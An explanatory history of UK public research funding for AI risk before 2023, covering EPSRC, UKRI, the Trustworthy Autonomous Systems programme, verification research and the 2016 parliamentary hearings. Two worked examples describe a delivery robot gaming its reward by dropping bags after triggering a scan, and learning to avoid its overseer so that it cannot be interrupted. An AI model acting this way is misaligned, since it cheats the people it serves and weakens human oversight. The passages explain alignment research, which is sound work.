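# UK public research funding for AI risk before the AI Safety Institute

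## How UK research money is awarded, and what counts as AI risk

British public funders had been paying for research on how AI might cause harm, and how to prevent it, for about a decade when the government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the best-known recipient of this funding in the UK. Before it was founded, most of the money went to two subjects. One was AI ethics, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and the social effects of AI in use. The other was the safe behaviour of autonomous systems, which are machines or programs, such as driverless cars, that sense, decide and act with little or no human control. Far less went to research on long-term AI risk, the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI much more capable than the systems that existed at the time.

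Research funding here means grants to researchers and the budgets of research institutes. It excludes the public money that regulators spend on writing and enforcing rules about the hazards of AI, because their budgets have a separate history.

### Who decides

Ministers set the science budget and choose some of its themes. Research councils, the public bodies that each fund a group of disciplines, run the competitions for grants. Other researchers choose the projects through peer review. The most important council for AI is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of UK university research in computing and engineering.

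Until 2018 EPSRC was one of seven separate councils, each with its own Royal Charter. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* revoked the charters and re-created the councils as committees of a new organisation, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which began work in April 2018. UKRI also had two other committees: Innovate UK, which supports businesses, and Research England, which pays block grants to English universities. EPSRC kept its name and field, so a researcher applying for a grant in 2019 still dealt with EPSRC. UKRI added a layer above the councils, with money for themes that crossed their boundaries. One of these funds, the Strategic Priorities Fund, later paid for the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme.

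The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* gives ministers a great deal of power over UKRI's funding. The Secretary of State may attach conditions to UKRI's grant, reserve part of it for a named council and direct how UKRI spends it, and UKRI must comply. In practice, however, the science department takes UKRI's advice before deciding its budget and each council's share, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

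The main restraint on ministers is the Haldane principle. The Act defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after an evaluation of the proposals' quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. British scientists had invoked it for decades as something close to a constitutional rule. Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a critical commentary on the draft law, pointed out that the Bill gave ministers an explicit power of direction and did not mention Haldane. The government gave way in March 2017 with an amendment that put the principle into legislation for the first time. The minister who moved it in the House of Lords called it "hugely symbolic", according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Bill Debate* (2017).

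The Haldane principle's legal protection is largely symbolic. The Act obliges the Secretary of State only to "have regard to" the principle, which covers individual proposals but not the choice of subjects. A minister can have £30 million spent on driverless cars, but choosing which professor receives the money would conflict with the principle. Peer review therefore explains at most part of why a whole field has no programme, because reviewers do not decide which programmes exist.

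Tracing a research theme back to a minister is harder than this division of labour suggests. The National Audit Office found 105 policy papers from 13 ministerial departments, published between 2021 and 2024, in which the government expected UKRI to play a part or relied on its work. Departments also told UKRI what they wanted through meetings, letters and spending reviews, and nobody ranked all these requests or gathered them in one place.

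### How a new subject gets in

The simplest way to get AI risk research funded is for a researcher to propose it. In responsive mode, EPSRC gives grants for projects on subjects the applicants choose, and peer reviewers judge the proposals. According to *EPSRC responsive mode standard research grant* (2023), a University of Cambridge notice to its own staff, applicants could come from any field in EPSRC's remit, including artificial intelligence, and could propose anything from a small feasibility study to a project costing several million pounds. No official had to approve the subject first. Applicants did need a suitable post, normally a lectureship or higher at a university or recognised research institute, which excluded independent researchers and most newcomers. They also had to persuade reviewers, which is probably harder in a field with few established people to review proposals.

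Bournemouth University told its researchers that EPSRC's governing council had committed, in its strategy for the years to 2021, to a ratio of 60 per cent community-led research to 40 per cent "strategic intervention".

In a directed programme, the funder or the government picks a theme, sets money aside and invites proposals on that theme alone. Peer reviewers still choose the winners from those proposals. For example, a call that UKRI (2021) issued under the TAS programme offered up to £3 million for as many as four projects on responsibility for autonomous systems. Reviewers first assessed each proposal by post, and a panel then interviewed and ranked the applicants whose reviews were good enough. The criteria included the usual ones of research quality, national importance and the strength of the team, and also "fit to call", which had the same primary weight as quality. A proposal on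 some other danger of AI would have failed on that criterion, however good it was.

Getting a new subject into a directed programme therefore means persuading whoever sets the programme's scope. Some of those people are council staff. EPSRC divides its portfolio into themes, and according to UKRI's *How we allocate our research budget*, a senior manager holds the budget for each theme and uses it to carry out the council's strategy. Researchers can also propose subjects themselves. In May 2018 EPSRC opened a scheme called Big Ideas, which Duvall described to colleagues at the University of Edinburgh in *EPSRC responds to a changing landscape*. Researchers submitted ideas too large for an ordinary grant, and EPSRC and an advisory group developed the promising ones into a business case to use when new money became available.

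Big Ideas had no budget of its own, and UKRI's *Shaping tomorrow through big ideas* says that most submissions never attracted significant funding. UKRI's example of a success is the TAS programme, which began as a Big Ideas submission and won £33 million from the Strategic Priorities Fund. Even when a programme is funded, the people who proposed it have no claim on the money and must compete for grants like everyone else, according to UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*. TAS is relevant to why British funding took the shape it did because researchers proposed its theme and officials then backed it.

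A priority can also come from a minister. In a speech at London Tech Week in June 2023, the Technology Secretary, Chloe Smith, announced £54 million for AI research, to be delivered through UKRI. According to the government's press release, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, £31 million of it was for work on responsible and trustworthy AI at the University of Southampton. Such an announcement is good evidence that ministers approved of a subject, though the idea may have come from someone else.

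New money also tended to be tied to a purpose. According to the government's *Research innovation funding allocation 2017 2021*, the core research and innovation budget of UKRI and its predecessors fell slightly, from £4,906 million in 2017-18 to £4,818 million in 2019-20. Over the same period, their allocation from the National Productivity Investment Fund, which the government had created to raise economic productivity, grew from £385 million to £1,003 million. Subjects that could plausibly claim to help industry and growth were better placed to win that money.

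UKRI has renamed these routes since the funding decisions discussed here. From April 2025, its *Funding modes* divides grants into "applicant-led", which includes responsive mode, and "targeted", where the funder sets a narrower remit. In April 2026 UKRI also reorganised most of its budget by purpose, and its *2026 budget allocations* says there will be a single targeted programme across all the councils for fields such as AI.

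### What a grant pays for

UK research councils pay 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, and the university must find the rest elsewhere, according to UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*. The university calculates this cost, which includes the researchers' time and a share of overheads such as administration and equipment. The 80 per cent rate dates from September 2005. Ministers planned at the time to raise it to 100 per cent by the end of that decade, according to CORDIS's *UK research gets funding boost*, but the rate never reached that level.

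A call for TAS research "nodes", the university teams that would each study one aspect of trustworthiness, shows what this does to the figures. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* gives the terms: up to £20.5 million at 80 per cent of full economic cost, for seven nodes, with a UKRI contribution of about £3 million each over roughly 42 months. If £3 million is 80 per cent of the cost, the whole project costs

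£3 million ÷ 0.8 = £3.75 million,

and the universities involved must find £750,000. Forty-two months is three and a half years, so UKRI pays

£3 million ÷ 3.5 ≈ £0.86 million a year.

That made a node a large award by British standards. The average UKRI grant won in competition was worth £0.5 million in 2022-23.

The true cost was probably higher still. Vorley, Roper and Nelles (2025), in *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants*, found that universities recover on average only about 70 per cent of the full cost of research, against the nominal 80. This is partly because applicants lower their cost estimates to look competitive, a habit that UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) discusses. At 70 per cent, a project that receives £3 million has a full cost of about £4.3 million.

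Headline totals usually give the funder's share. The call for the TAS programme's coordinating hub, reproduced in ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, offered up to £11.7 million at 80 per cent of full economic cost. When the winner was announced, the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) put the hub's funding at £12 million, plainly the same sum rounded up. The programme's £33 million is therefore almost certainly the public contribution too, so the full economic cost of the research would have been around £41 million.

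### Four kinds of work under one name

Researchers and funders have used the terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" for at least four kinds of work. The differences are easiest to see in a single example, such as a small robot that delivers groceries along pavements. A learned model steers the robot, and the designers trained that model partly by rewarding it for each on-time delivery.

Assurance is the production of evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use, such as a robot travelling at a given speed on particular pavements among the people who use them. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it covers 0.3 metres before it starts braking and about 1.1 metres while stopping. It therefore needs about 1.4 metres of clear pavement. Engineers can program the controller to brake whenever the sensors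 report an obstacle within two metres. They can then use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property, to show that the controller always follows this rule, but the proof does not cover pedestrians whom the sensors miss.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed or unfamiliar. For example, a robust vision model in a robot would still recognise a pedestrian in sleet, in an unusual costume, or in a coat printed with a pattern designed to fool it. Researchers disturb the images by measured amounts, record how far the model's accuracy falls, and look for training methods that reduce the fall.

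A pavement robot raises questions for AI ethics even if it never hits anybody. Its cameras film everyone on the street, and the company may serve only neighbourhoods with wide pavements and rich customers. If there is an accident, somebody has to answer for it, whether the operator, the manufacturer or the firm that trained the model. The 2021 call on responsibility invited work on such questions, covering accountability, privacy, bias and the several legal and moral senses of being responsible.

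Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. The grocery robot's designers wanted customers to get their groceries, but they rewarded a successful scan at the door. A model could learn to trigger the scan and drop the bag in the hedge, even with working sensors and an intact braking rule. Someone would soon notice this on a pavement. The worry about long-term risk is that a system could be capable enough to behave well while people are checking and to resist correction later, which the grocery robot does not illustrate well.

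These categories overlap. An assurance case for the robot needs evidence of robustness, which many people who work on alignment count as part of their own field. When the TAS hub was launched in 2020, Anna Angus-Smyth, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, said that the programme would ensure that autonomous systems "operate in line with human values", a phrase that could also appear in an alignment paper. But the same announcement, from the University of Southampton, listed application areas including financial services, defence, healthcare and autonomous vehicles, and quoted the minister Nadhim Zahawi on raising public confidence in innovations such as automated cars. A search of grant titles and press releases for mentions of values or safety would therefore return a good deal of work that had nothing to do with systems more capable than people.

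How much the UK spent on AI risk before November 2023 therefore depends on which of these kinds of work one counts. A total that includes assurance and ethics would include the whole £33 million of the TAS programme. It is hard to say that any particular part of that money counts as alignment funding, because the seven topics in the node call were trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation.

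There is no official total for UK public research spending on AI risk. In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, UKRI's chief executive said in 2026 that even its total investment in AI had been complicated to work out, because the money came from around a dozen sources. He gave this as a reason for the new budget. The National Audit Office found that UKRI only became able to analyse its spending by strategic area with an algorithm in 2024, and that gaps in the data still limited its view of about 15 per cent of its grants. Most of those grants were small and old, which makes it harder to reconstruct what the councils funded in the 2010s.

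## Robotics, safety engineering and responsible innovation before 2017

By 2015, British researchers could get public money to prove that an autonomous vehicle would obey a safety rule, and EPSRC had a written policy on the social effects of the research it funded. AI became a government priority only in 2017. The safety research grew out of robotics and older safety engineering for aircraft, nuclear plants and oil rigs. Public disputes over food strongly influenced EPSRC's policy.

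### Robotics as an industrial priority

In August 2011 EPSRC formed a partnership on autonomous systems with BAE Systems, the oilfield company Schlumberger, the National Nuclear Laboratory, Sellafield Ltd, Network Rail, the software firm SciSys, the UK Space Agency and Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. According to EPSRC's *£16 million boost for UK robotics* (2012), the partnership backed 22 university projects with £16 million, or about £0.7 million each. Industry contributed more than £4 million, partly as access to laboratories and equipment.

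Applicants had to work on at least one of seven topics, which included sensing, planning, learning and the verification of autonomous systems. Verification was probably included because partners that operate nuclear plants or railways have to satisfy a safety regulator before they let a machine act on its own. But none of the six projects that EPSRC described in its announcement was about verification, and most of the money seems to have been spent on getting the machines to work.

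In January 2013 David Willetts, the minister for universities and science, named robotics as one of eight technologies that the government would back. In *Eight great technologies*, the speech that set out the policy, he argued that Britain funded broad science and kept its markets flexible, but neglected technologies on their way from the laboratory to the market. Robotics qualified because Britain was good at software and data handling, and it needed help because the research was scattered across many industries, with no large firm to lead it. Willetts did not mention safety in his remarks on robotics. He said that the list distilled work by experts in the research councils and elsewhere and was not his personal view, so robotics became a ministerial priority at least partly because of their work.

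Robotics was one of the smaller priorities in the UK government's *£600 million funding boost for science and research*, which gave it £35 million, about 6 per cent of the new money, compared with £189 million for big data and £88 million for synthetic biology.

In 2014 a group of academics and companies that the government had set up published a national robotics strategy, written by David Lane of Heriot-Watt University and Rob Buckingham of the Culham fusion laboratory. Greg Clark, who had succeeded Willetts, replied to its eight recommendations in an open letter. The main sums that EPSRC and Clark (2015), in *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy*, reported were these:

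| Year | Sum | Purpose | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | £16m | 22 university projects on autonomous systems | EPSRC and eight partners |
| 2013 | £35m | Equipment for leading robotics laboratories | Government |
| 2014 | £20m | Four doctoral training centres | Government |
| 2014 | £19m | Driverless car trials in four towns and cities | Two departments, through Innovate UK |
| By 2015 | up to £10m | Research towards a fully autonomous car | EPSRC and Jaguar Land Rover |
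| 2015 | £5m | Mobile robotics at the University of Oxford | EPSRC |

Clark dealt with possible harms mainly under two recommendations, on standards and regulation and on public engagement. He also agreed to set up a leadership council for the field. Two and a half years later, the National Audit Office's *Research and development case study* (2017) still found "an absence of strategic leadership".

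The auditors put actual and planned government investment in robotics since 2012 at over £300 million, including £100 million of research council grants and a £100 million driverless car programme shared with industry. They also quoted an estimate that 80 per cent of the funding for British robotics research came from the European Union. If that is roughly right, British ministers controlled less than half of this funding. Neither Clark nor the auditors separated research on making robots safe from research on making them work, so only an unknown part of the £300 million counts as spending on AI risk, even on a generous definition.

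### Assurance cases

British engineers wrote formal safety arguments for dangerous machinery long before they were asked to write them for robots. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that an installation is safe enough to run. The nuclear and defence sectors used similar documents. When computers took over flight controls and railway signalling, safety arguments had to cover software too, and the University of York became a leading centre for research on how to make them. BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce sponsored work there. In the 1990s York researchers, including Tim Kelly, developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim.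 York was also one of the 19 universities in EPSRC's 2012 round.

An assurance case is the general form of a safety case, and the claim at its top can also concern some other property, such as security. For the grocery robot, the author might start with the claim that it is safe enough to deliver on the pavements of one town at up to 1.5 metres a second. The author then breaks this into smaller claims and ties each of them to evidence:

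- The controller always brakes when the sensors report an obstacle within two metres. The evidence is a formal proof about the controller.
- The robot stops within two metres of such a report. The evidence is the calculation that gave 1.4 metres, together with braking tests on wet and icy pavements.
- The sensors miss very few of the pedestrians who come within two metres. The evidence is a set of street trials.

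The author then looks for gaps. For example, none of the three claims covers a child who might step out from a doorway one metre ahead. The author has to either add a claim, with its own evidence, or restrict the use, such as by lowering the speed near doorways.

The claim about the sensors is the weakest. Suppose the robot meets 3,000 pedestrians in its trials and misses none. A standard statistical rule then says, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate of misses is below

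3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

On that evidence, a robot that passes 500 people a day could still miss one every two days. The rule also assumes that the trial streets resemble the real ones. More trials would tighten the figure but would not make it a proof.

The method depends on someone being able to state what the system is for. That is easy for a delivery robot or an autopilot, but much harder for a general-purpose system that people will use in ways its makers never considered.

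### Model checking a decision-making agent

Model checking, in which a computer program searches every state that a system can reach for a breach of a rule, could prove that the controller always brakes. From 2014 EPSRC funded Verifiable Autonomy, a project that applied this technique to machines that make decisions. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Liverpool worked on it with engineers at Sheffield and with Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

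In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) separated decision-making from steering in vehicles that follow one another in a convoy behind a professional driver. Ordinary feedback controllers keep each vehicle in its lane and at the right distance from the one ahead. A small program above them, the agent, makes choices such as when to join or leave the convoy. The agent has explicit beliefs ("the leader has agreed") and goals ("join the convoy"), and each of its plans starts with a condition on them. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. The leader sends its agreement only when the gap is ready, and the joining vehicle must not change lane until it receives that agreement.

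A much smaller agent can show how the check works. Suppose it has three yes-or-no beliefs: that a convoy is alongside, that the convoy has a gap, and that the leader has given permission. These can combine in eight ways. The rule is that the agent never joins a convoy without permission. A sound program joins only when all three beliefs are true, while a careless one joins whenever it believes there is a convoy with a gap.

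| Convoy alongside | Gap open | Permission | Sound program | Careless program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | waits | waits |
| no | no | yes | waits | waits |
| no | yes | no | waits | waits |
| no | yes | yes | waits | waits |
| yes | no | no | waits | waits |
| yes | no | yes | waits | waits |
| yes | yes | no | waits | **joins** |
| yes | yes | yes | joins | joins |

The checker starts from the agent's opening state, say with all three beliefs false, and tries every change its surroundings could cause: a convoy appears, a gap opens, a message arrives. It records each new state and what the agent does there, and stops when it finds no new states. The sound program joins in only one state, where it has permission, so the rule holds in every state. With the careless program, the checker stops at the seventh row and prints the chain of events that led there, so that the programmer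 can see what to fix. In the procedure that Kamali and colleagues used, the gap opens before the leader agrees, so the careless agent would join too early in ordinary use.

Real agents have far more states. Twenty beliefs give over a million combinations and thirty give over a billion, before counting goals and half-finished plans. Kamali and colleagues checked the agent's actual code, which matters for certification, but their tool was too slow to check a whole convoy. They therefore checked each agent by itself, in simplified surroundings that allowed at least everything that could happen on the real road, and used a faster tool to check timing across a model of the convoy. Members of the group later extended the system in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) and could keep the earlier proofs without rerunning them.

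The proof shows only that the agent never joins unless it *believes* it has permission. It does not cover how the agent forms this or any other belief. Kamali and colleagues left the vehicle's controllers to the standard mathematics of control engineering and replaced the surroundings with a simplified model. In a car that uses a neural network for perception, the network would determine whether the agent believes a gap is open. If the network misclassifies a grey lorry as empty road, the agent follows the rule by asking for and receiving permission before it joins, but still hits the lorry. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later tried to prove properties of the networks themselves.

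*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied model checking to a robot's choice between harms. In Winfield's earlier experiments, a small robot crossed a floor with a hole in it while other robots, standing in for people, rolled towards the hole. The robot simulated the outcome of each possible action. It normally kept clear of people, but it could move into a person's path to turn them aside. It saved the person every time when only one was in danger, but when there were two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

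The checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a simulated five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. They noted that this result partly reflected how they had set up the grid.

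Dennis and other colleagues went further with Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Its designers gave the agent a policy that ranks bad outcomes, such as different kinds of collision and breaches of the rules of the air. Model checking then showed that the agent chose a plan that broke a principle only when every other available plan was worse under that policy.

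This comes close to alignment, but it works only if the designers can write their values down as a ranking and the machine makes decisions using a program small enough to search. A large neural network that maps camera images directly to actions has no list of beliefs to search. The proof can also succeed when the ranking is wrong.

### GM crops and the ethics of robots

British research funders began the 2010s anxious to avoid another dispute like the one over genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s campaigners, newspapers and then supermarkets had turned against GM food, and protesters had pulled up trial crops. Trust was already low after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, in which ministers insisted for years that British beef was safe and then, in 1996, announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human one.

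Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, treat the BSE and GM crop controversies as background to EPSRC's later policy. In their account, scientific institutions had tried to win trust by educating the public, assuming that people objected because they did not understand the science. After the controversies, the institutions began to consult people earlier, while the direction of the research was still open. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, Durham University's case study for the national research assessment (REF), gives a similar account and treats GM crop trials as the obvious example of a controversy that made funders rethink their procedures. Neither source is detached, since two of the Owen paper's authors helped to write EPSRC's policy and the Durham case study promotes the work of one of them. Still, roboticists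 were drawing the same comparison.

In September 2010 about 25 people met in a hotel in the New Forest to discuss the ethics of robots, at a workshop that EPSRC ran with the Arts and Humanities Research Council. It grew out of a discussion at EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel the previous November, as Winfield wrote at the time in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010). Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted the text that the group had put online in 2011. It consists of five rules for people who design, sell or use robots, and seven messages for researchers. Paraphrased, the rules are:

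1. Do not design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Make robots safe and secure, like any other product.
4. Do not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group rejected the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he had addressed them to robots, whereas the group thought responsibility lies with people. Robots, they wrote, are "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify". This was sensible for a care robot or a vacuum cleaner in 2010, and it gave lawyers something definite to work with, since the group suggested a register of responsible owners like the one for cars. But this view depends on people specifying the goals they mean, and alignment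 researchers worry that they may not. The scheme also had no obvious place for a system that its owner could not control.

The messages to researchers were meant in large part to keep the public's trust. In them, Boden and colleagues warned that irresponsible work could put roboticists in the same position as GM crop scientists, where "nothing they say in the press has any consequence". They wanted researchers to address public concerns, including those of science fiction writers, and to contact journalists who printed erroneous stories. They accepted that some worries about robots were legitimate, but thought that "fear-mongering has already happened".

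The principles had more influence than most workshop reports. The British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited them in their 2015 research agenda for "robust and beneficial" AI, which also covered systems far more capable than those that existed then.

EPSRC meanwhile developed a policy for all its subjects. In 2009, in a call for nanoscience projects, it required applicants for the first time to reflect on the wider social, health and environmental risks of their work. In 2011 it commissioned Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe to write a general framework, and in 2013 it adopted a version under the name "responsible innovation". Another case study from the national assessment, REF's *Responsible Innovation*, lists £37,000 from EPSRC for the pilot and £54,586 from the Economic and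 Social Research Council for the framework. The two sums together equal about a quarter of one per cent of the £35 million for robotics equipment.

The framework has four steps, which EPSRC abbreviates to AREA: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. A team building the grocery robot would first *anticipate* its possible effects. For example, wheelchair users might lose pavement space. EPSRC asks teams to explore such effects, not to predict them. The team would then *reflect* on why it is building the robot and what it is assuming, and *engage* residents and other outsiders in discussing these questions. Finally, it would *act* on the answers, perhaps by making the robot narrower or dropping the project.

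A machine-learning researcher could have used these steps to think about catastrophic risk. But the framework was mostly advice on how to conduct research whose subject the applicant had already chosen, and it came with hardly any money for studying harms. EPSRC's field had no large budget for responsibility in autonomous systems as a subject in itself until the TAS programme. In his 2015 letter, Clark recommended the framework to roboticists in response to a recommendation about "changing public perceptions".

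Researchers largely ignored EPSRC's responsible innovation framework. Owen and colleagues searched 299 EPSRC calls from 2013 to 2017 and found responsible innovation mentioned in 58 (19 per cent). Most of those referred applicants to the framework in standard wording and required nothing further, and only two explicitly tied it to the assessment of proposals. An EPSRC employee told them that the council had included it for "topics of a sensitive nature". Quantum technology, synthetic biology and the doctoral training centres accounted for 81 per cent of the value of funded projects that mentioned it. Between 2009 and early 2017, EPSRC received eight responsive-mode proposals that mentioned responsible innovation and funded two.

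## What Parliament and ministers heard about long-term AI risk, 2015 to 2018

In May 2016 a researcher told a committee of MPs that too few people were studying how to keep very capable AI systems aligned with human interests, and suggested that the government support more of that work. The head of EPSRC gave evidence at the same hearing. The MPs did not include the suggestion in their main recommendations, and neither did a House of Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. Private donors, a British charity and a European public funder paid for much of British universities' research on long-term risk in those years.

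### The hearing of May 2016

The Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. It had earlier asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one. In its first submission to the inquiry, the government listed bodies that were discussing the social effects of robotics but did not include itself. When asked to clarify, it accepted that it had a part in "managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". The MPs recorded this with some irritation in their report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

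Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing by quoting the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), shows that the first panel was not worried. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, said that general AI, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's, was "an extremely long way away". When an MP asked whether AI might get out of control as in the film *The Terminator*, Jennings replied that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because researchers did not know how to build such a system.

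Rob Buckingham, co-author of the 2014 robotics strategy, was less certain about the very long term. He objected that talk of science fiction distracted from jobs and growth, which needed decisions now. Philip Nelson, who ran EPSRC and chaired Research Councils UK, the councils' joint body, thought using and regulating the technology properly would prevent such scenarios "right away".

The MPs also had more immediate concerns. One MP, Matt Warman, set "the Skynet problem" aside to ask who would lose their jobs. The MPs' report described a Google photo app that had labelled black people as gorillas, and press stories about DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, and its access to NHS patient records. These were good reasons to fund research on bias and privacy. They counted against research on long-term risk only if the money had to come from the same small budget, or if Jennings was right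 about the timing.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who spoke after the first panel, disagreed with Jennings about the timing. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. He said that in surveys of AI researchers, the average expert gave AI an even chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders.

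Blackwood asked whether it was too early for research on checking what a learning system would do. Cotton-Barratt answered that it would be too early for most technologies, because safety research gets easier once there is something to test. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large that it was worth designing for more powerful systems in advance. Little such work was under way, which he attributed mostly to a shortage of people doing it. Reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, so he did not think anyone should assume it would be easy.

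The two sides disagreed mainly about when human-level AI would arrive, and neither had strong evidence. Jennings relied on his own judgement of how hard the problem was, while Cotton-Barratt cited surveys that he conceded were biased. But Cotton-Barratt's case required much less certainty, because a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s would have justified some research in 2016. A doctoral student who started that autumn would not have finished until about 2020.

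He asked for public support when answering the last question of the day, about how the government could prepare society for AI. He said the government could help people understand the eventual impacts "by supporting the academic research community or perhaps by internal studies". He named no sum, programme or funder, and the hearing ended without a follow-up question. Nelson had been far more specific about robotics. He wanted a national initiative with about half a dozen hubs, modelled on EPSRC's quantum technology hubs, at a cost of "hundreds of millions".

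### Learning systems that nobody could verify

Most of the scientists at the hearing agreed that software that adapts posed a safety problem. Jennings explained that engineers could already prove useful things about software that stays the same, if they were willing to pay for the tools, but did not know how to do this in general for adaptive software, "which is why basic research is needed". Nelson called it "a fundamental problem in science", which seems at odds with his assurance a few minutes later that regulation would take care of the worst scenarios.

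A model checker can prove that the grocery robot's controller always brakes for a reported obstacle. If the robot then adjusts its controller after every delivery, the proof no longer applies to the program it runs. In written evidence to the inquiry, the UK-RAS Network, a group of robotics centres that EPSRC funded, called the verification of systems that change in this way "extremely challenging", and Innovate UK saw "no clear paths" to it.

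Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told the MPs that his field had concentrated on small gains in performance and treated interpreting its algorithms as a secondary goal, but that this was starting to change. In their report, the MPs gave two examples from June 2016, both close to alignment. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The other was work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on what the press called a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid interruption.

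A system can learn to avoid interruption without anyone intending it. Suppose the grocery robot earns one point for each on-time delivery and can choose between two routes. The short route passes its overseer's office, and if nobody stops the robot there it is always on time. The long route avoids the office, and the robot is on time nine times in ten. The overseer stops it on half of its trips past the office, and those deliveries fail. A robot that learns from its average results will value the short route at

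0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and the long one at 0.9, so it will learn to keep away from the person who can stop it. One remedy is to change the learning rule so that interrupted trips do not count. The short route then keeps its value of 1, and the robot carries on passing the office.

The MPs therefore knew of an example of technical alignment research that was partly done in Britain. They cited it to show that progress was under way, but did not ask whether public funders should pay for more.

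### A commission in place of a research programme

FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and two allied organisations sent the inquiry a joint submission. The MPs quoted its proposal for a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Jennings had praised the same model at the hearing, and contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified plants, where he thought nobody had engaged the public early enough. So a commission had support from people who worried about general AI and from people who thought it remote.

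The MPs adopted the idea and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine how "recent and potential developments in AI" affected society, ethics and the law, set out principles, and advise on any regulation. The word "potential" meant that it could consider long-term risk, and the MPs cited FHI and the Cambridge centre as evidence that Britain led the world in thinking about such questions. But the commission would have been an advisory body, and the MPs did not specify a research budget for it.

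The MPs dealt with research funding in a separate chapter on robotics and Britain's competitive position. EPSRC's funding for robotics had tripled since 2010 to £33.8 million, but Research Councils UK complained that the field still lacked critical mass. The MPs asked for the leadership council that Greg Clark had promised in 2015, and for a national robotics strategy with government financial support. They treated safety as a question of governance and research funding as a question of industrial strength, and the shortage of safety researchers that Cotton-Barratt had described did not fit well under either.

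Tania Mathias, by then the interim chair, introduced the report by saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars* (WiredGov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). Even the Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed FHI, stressed transparency, bias and accountability when it announced its researchers' contribution.

The government replied on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*) but never set up the commission in the form the MPs wanted. In a 2017 Royal Society statement, the leaders of a joint Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance welcomed what they took to be a signal that ministers would "draw on expertise" to find the right principles and regulation. This suggests the government preferred to wait for advice from such bodies.

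The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged ministers to move faster on robotics and AI, warning in a letter of "serious consequences" if Britain adopted the technology too slowly.

### The Lords report of 2018

The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. It worked for nine months and published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. Clement-Jones later told the House that members had reached a "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018).

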